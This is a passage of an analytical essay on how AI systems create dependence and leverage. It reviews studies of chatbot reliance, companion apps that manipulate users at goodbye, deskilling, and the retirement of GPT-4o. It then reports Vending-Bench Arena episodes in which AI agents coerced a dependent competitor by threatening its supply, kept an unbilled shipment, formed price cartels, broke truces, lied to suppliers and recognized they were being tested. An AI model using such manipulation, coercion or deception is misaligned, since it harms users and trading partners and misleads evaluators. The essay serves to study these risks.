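Sharma and colleagues studied chatbot use outside experiments. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.) Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

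In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values, often with regret. For instance, some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and then felt it wasn't really from them. So users can penalize harm through their ratings if they notice it while they are still talking to the chatbot. Users who had come to believe something false usually didn't notice, and they also rated those conversations above average.

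This is evidence of an incentive, but not quite of an incentive to create reliance. Sharma and colleagues treated reliance as a risk factor for harm rather than a harm in itself, and they didn't report how users rated the conversations that showed reliance.

Some users asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people, either because they had none or because they had rejected it. We can't tell from single conversations whether these people lost their support after turning to Claude or turned to Claude because they had none.

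### Companions that object to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot instead of closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then announcing that it was leaving.

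In five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies were manipulative. Examples included complaints that the user was leaving too soon and hints at something the user would miss. The rates ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' well-being, produced none.

The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that companies earning more from longer use end up with clingier chatbots, but one app is weak evidence. Chai also had the lowest rate of the five, even though it is the company known to have trained on conversation length. The audit can't show whether the manipulative replies came from training, from the company's instructions to the model, or from the model imitating the many needy characters in fiction.

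De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received one of six responses. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
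| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. In a sample of those who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. A scoring model like Chai's would have counted most of these chatbot replies as successes if the user answered even once.

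An extra minute of chat doesn't make anyone dependent, and the experiment didn't measure what else people had in their lives. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that trained its chatbot on conversation length would reward these tactics, even though it might find that they drove people away if it tracked users for months.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

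People who keep returning to a chatbot don't necessarily enjoy it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguished returning from enjoyment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

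The warm versions were never more helpful than the cold ones, but after the first conversation people found them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and people had grown to like the cold ones more.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and desire to seek AI companionship in the future. Sadness increased over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, though mostly in the last week, when people knew they would soon lose access.

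For 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while enjoyment declined, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics.

Ratings from first conversations would thus exaggerate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run. Collecting ratings after a month would shrink the incentive to make it warm from 11 points to 4. Measuring return visits instead might not shrink the incentive at all, because people's wish for companionship persisted after their enjoyment declined.

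Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest, which people found off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the warmth of the experiment's unmodified model to the level that produced the most attachment.

A month of short daily chats with the warm versions could make people want the chatbot more, but it had no detectable effect on their loneliness or their ties to friends and family.

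### What happens to time with other people

Heavier use might do more harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers randomly assigned only the topic and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to chat, so something else, such as a bad month, could have made them both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

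*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through less contact with people, but the link is statistical, so causation could run in either direction.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment on how chatbots affect people's social lives. The researchers had 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States give up AI, some for two weeks and the others for one day. The longer break left people less lonely and increased their contact with others.

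Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Only 3.2 percent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. A possible explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet ask a colleague, and then talk about other things too.

The experiment suggests that everyday use crowds out contact with people, but that the damage is easy to reverse, because other people were still there when participants turned to them. These users had lost less of their ability to find company elsewhere than their hours with ChatGPT might imply, though the same may not be true of their ability to work without it.

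A chatbot may help people who have little company. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being. In another study it cites, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI. A lonely user can thus be better off with the chatbot than without it, but worse off than with a person they might have met instead.

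### Skills that fade with use

People who use AI at work can lose skills they no longer practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel for growths. Four Polish centers had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

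The doctors' performance without the system got worse, even though the system couldn't gain from that and nobody had trained it on their approval. The comparison wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with textbooks, a standard chatbot, or a chatbot that gave hints from teachers instead of answers. The standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent, but students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group on an exam taken without it. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice grades by 127 percent and did almost no harm to exam scores.

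The students who used the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less. If they had rated it after practice, they would have had good reason to approve of it, so training on their ratings would have favored a chatbot that gives students the answers. A better design avoided most of the loss in learning, but only because the researchers cared about how students did on the exam.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Those people are still more dependent, because they would lose more if GPS failed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely GPS is to fail, who controls it, and whether people knew what they were giving up.

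### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing that about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

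The users' attachment made it harder for OpenAI to stop offering the model and kept it available for another six months. We would expect this from the argument about dependence and shutdown, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring it about. Users organized the protests and OpenAI decided how to respond. Training on approval can produce a chatbot that people grow fond of even if the model has no representation of being retired.

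People also mourn things that can't have wanted to survive or tried to protect themselves. For example, De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic roleplay feature.

To show that a model sought users' attachment to protect itself, researchers would have to vary what it could gain from that attachment. They could tell it in some conversations that popular models stay in service and in others that its retirement date is final, then compare how hard it tries to win the user over. If it behaved the same way in both, that behavior would be a habit from training. The events of 2025 and 2026 include no such comparison.

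### What developers and lawmakers have done

Developers have started to write rules against fostering reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with a section on users' real-world ties. Under that section, the models should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, even with users who see it as a companion.

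Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out flattery and any attempt to increase engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them do that. Claude can comfort someone who relies on it for emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

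This is close to asking whether B would have agreed to the loss of a fallback, but the model has to guess what someone would endorse, and a rule has an effect only if training rewards following it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgment, and let the preference model choose among them. Choosing from more replies didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. So the preference model didn't add much to the problem, but training with it wouldn't have removed the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the test came before Anthropic published the constitution, so it doesn't measure the new rules' effect.

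Lawmakers have mostly required warnings and help in a crisis. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

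An earlier draft of the California bill came closer to addressing the incentive. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may not reduce reliance much. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but flattery swayed their judgment just as much. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway. A reminder every three hours would not have appeared in their five- to ten-minute conversations, though it may reach the heaviest users of companion apps.

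From July 2027, companies in California will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures may show whether safeguards against suicide are in use, but not whether people are finding it harder to manage without the chatbot.

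## AI agents that trade and negotiate

An AI agent that runs a business can profit when another party lacks alternatives. In a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, one model got a competitor to depend on it for inventory, then used that dependence to control the competitor's prices.

### A competitor becomes a customer

The simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, grew out of a single-player test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. In that test, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers are adversarial and deliveries can arrive late, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test by the research group Epoch AI. In the arena, several models run machines at the same location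 and can email and trade with each other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes a contest in the arena. An earlier version of Mythos Preview competed with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent was told to maximize its profits relative to the others'. After a year, the most profitable agents would keep operating and the rest would face shutdown.

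The Mythos version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off its supply. Neither of the other two models did this. The Mythos version also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Andon Labs considered the Mythos version substantially more aggressive than the other two, which were more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

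Anthropic regretted that it couldn't give Andon Labs the final version to test. The final version behaved somewhat better towards others in Anthropic's other tests, and Anthropic expected at least a modest improvement in the arena too. But few of those tests combined several agents with long runs, so they are a poor substitute. Anthropic doesn't report how many games the contest included, or any prices or messages from the episode.

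### What the competitor had to fall back on

In a dispute with the Mythos version, the competitor could sell its remaining stock (its disagreement payoff) or switch permanently to another supplier (its outside option). Anthropic doesn't explain how the competitor's fallback became poor enough for the threat to matter.

An agent could make competitors dependent on it by selling to them cheaply. A competitor that gets good prices from the agent may stop looking for other suppliers, and then have no alternative when it runs out of stock. An agent can also mislead its rivals. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6, in earlier arena games, steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and sold goods at a markup to those that urgently needed stock. The steering made competitors' alternatives worse, while the markup only exploited a weakness they already had.

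Suppose the competitor sells 100 cans a week at $2.00. It used to pay a supplier $1.00 a can, but the agent offers cans at $0.80, and the competitor's weekly profit rises from $100 to $120. If the competitor could return to the old supplier overnight, it would lose only $20 a week without the agent. But if its machine is empty and a new order takes a week to arrive, it would lose the whole $120 in the first week after the agent stopped selling to it.

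The agent now demands that the competitor charge $2.50. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so suppose the competitor's sales fall to 40 cans a week. The competitor then makes $68 a week, which is still more than it would make with nothing to sell.

If the agent pays $0.60 a can and the other 60 customers buy from its own machine at $2.00, it makes $84 a week from them and $8 from the wholesale trade. Before, it made $20 a week, all from the wholesale trade, so the threat earns it another $72 a week.

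The agent could earn even more in the first week by cutting the competitor off, because it would make $140 if all 100 customers came to its machine. The threat to do so is therefore credible without a binding commitment, unlike the mill's threat to pay the shops. But the competitor would have a new supplier a week later, and the agent could no longer dictate its price. Dictating the price earns more if the competitor accepts it for at least two weeks.

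A competitor with any foresight would pay the higher price, order from another supplier the same day, and stop buying from the agent once that order arrived. Unless the agent can also keep other suppliers away, its power lasts only while the competitor puts off looking for them.

### Rewarding an agent for its lead

Under the arena's instructions, the agents had to maximize their profits relative to their competitors', whereas a business normally wants profit for itself. An agent therefore gained as much from a competitor losing a dollar as from earning one itself.

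The table applies the bargaining formula with equal weights to both objectives. This assumes the two parties still divide the surplus by the same rule.

| Change | Value if only own profit counts | Value if the lead counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 off the other side's fallback, deal reached | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| $1 added to own fallback, deal reached | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| $1 added to the total value of the deal | $0.50 | $0 |
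| $1 off the other side's fallback, no deal | $0 | $1.00 |
| $1 added to own fallback, no deal | $1.00 | $1.00 |

An agent that wants a lead over its counterpart gains from weakening that counterpart, even if the talks then fail. It also has no reason to offer better service when both sides would benefit equally, because its lead would stay the same. The instructions therefore removed two reasons the agent would otherwise have had not to interfere, but they didn't make interference better than acquiring options of its own.

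If only two agents were playing and each cared only about beating the other, they would have no reason to trade, because any deal that put one ahead would put the other behind. With a third agent, two can trade and both improve their position relative to the third. So the competitor may have had a sensible reason to buy from the Mythos version, or it may not have considered how the deal would affect its ranking.

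Having a dependent competitor could help the model avoid shutdown only by improving the model's rank. The model gained no hold over the people running the test, so the episode is not a case of an AI making itself hard to switch off, though the threat of shutdown makes it look like one.

### What later models did

Andon Labs saw a similar plan two months later from a newer model, Claude Fable 5. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. In its reasoning, it described "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." This reasoning is better evidence of purpose than the outcome alone would be, because a cheap wholesaler can end up with dependent customers without intending to. Fable 5 expected the dependence and counted it as an advantage. Andon Labs presents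 this as a plan, however, so it is weaker evidence than the Mythos episode of what a model will do to a competitor.

Claude Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, had largely dropped such tactics. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and found none of the kinds of deceptive or power-seeking behavior it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs lists using supply to dictate a competitor's prices among the tactics of those three models as a group. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 did not do this in the contest with Mythos, so it isn't clear whether any model other than Mythos ever did.

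Opus 4.8 may have behaved better partly because it had less opportunity to misbehave. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, so it couldn't easily become a low-priced wholesaler to its competitors, and it often left its own machine mostly empty. Still, both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 in the arena, so Fable 5's tendency to control competitors didn't bring it success.

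Most of the misconduct that Andon Labs reports is price collusion, which is a different matter. In a cartel, sellers agree to keep prices high, and any of them can leave by cutting its price. Customers do lose a cheaper alternative, but no seller comes to need another for its supplies. The two behaviors don't have to rise and fall together:

- Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.
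- Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It was also an unreliable partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) counts 11 truces that it broke, against two for GPT and one for Kimi.
- Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

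The main findings on Opus 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 do not include control over a competitor's supply. These models improved their position in another way, by lying about their alternatives. Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price.

Opus 5.5 pretended to have a better outside option than it did. Such a lie can work as well as a real offer until someone checks. It takes only one email, while finding a cheaper supplier takes work and making a competitor dependent takes weeks. An agent willing to lie may therefore have little need to do either.

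### How far the evidence goes

Andon Labs selected these few episodes from long games because they were striking. A model's clean record also means little when it has played so few games. Opus 5.5 played four arena games in the September tests, and a model that tried to make a competitor dependent in one game out of five would get through four games without an attempt 41 percent of the time.

The models also often knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that thinks this way might treat real people better. But Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was probably against the rules, and Andon Labs thinks the model was motivated by fear of bad consequences rather than ethics. A model like that might behave worse where it expected no penalty. So we can't assume that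 simulations make models look worse than they are.

Recognizing the test can also distort a model's ordinary business decisions. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake and placed only small orders, so it didn't qualify for wholesale prices. A model with that suspicion is unlikely to build a wholesale business, even if it would in a real market.

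The models may merely have played the game well. Anyone told to beat the competition or face shutdown might try to control a competitor's supplies, and in a board game nobody would mind. That is a fair reason not to infer that Mythos Preview wants power over others in general. But agents that companies deploy to make money will have similar goals, so they might behave the same way. If the instructions explain most of the behavior, better instructions should reduce it. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI managers in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behavior in every model tested.

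Andon Labs has since moved to real markets with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Nobody depends on these businesses yet. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503.

### The missing experiment

We can't tell from the arena whether language models generally bargain harder when the other side has worse alternatives. Opus 4.6 charged desperate competitors a markup, but we don't know what it would have charged a competitor with plenty of stock.

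*Market-Bench*, by Zheng, Duan and colleagues, comes closer to a controlled setting. Models act as retailers that bid for limited stock on a fixed budget, then set prices and write slogans. A retailer that wins an auction leaves less stock for the others. But it may have bought the stock only to sell it, so we can't tell from its bids whether it was also trying to deprive its competitors.

No published experiment seems to let a model choose between improving its own alternatives and worsening its counterpart's, with the two choices otherwise equal. Such an experiment could build on Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments with people. In the first stage, models would divide $100 under the same rules, with random disagreement payoffs. Many games would show how much a model gains from each dollar cut from the other side's disagreement payoff, and whether it gains more than people do.

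In a second stage, the model could make one purchase before bargaining starts. It could add $10 to its own disagreement payoff, take $10 off its counterpart's, add $10 to the total being divided, or buy nothing. With equal bargaining weights, each purchase should gain the model $5, or whatever amount the first stage showed. A model that maximized only its own money would choose the cheapest purchase. If it paid $4 to improve its own position when it could have weakened the other side for $1, it would be giving up $3 to avoid doing harm. If it paid extra to weaken the other side, it would be pursuing something besides money.

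Some variations would help identify the motive. The counterpart could have an outside option of $40 instead of a disagreement payoff. Damaging that option should gain the model nothing, so a model that did it anyway would either have misunderstood the bargain or be acting from habit or spite. The researchers could tell half the models to maximize their own profit and the other half to maximize their lead, which would show how much of the arena's result came from its prompt. They could also add a rule against coercion or present the task as a real purchase.

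Researchers would need about 200 games with each model to distinguish one that weakens its counterpart in 10 percent of games from one that does so in 20 percent. A single-player year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $476 in fees with Opus 5.5, so 200 runs would cost about $95,000 per model. A bargaining game of a dozen messages would cost far less.
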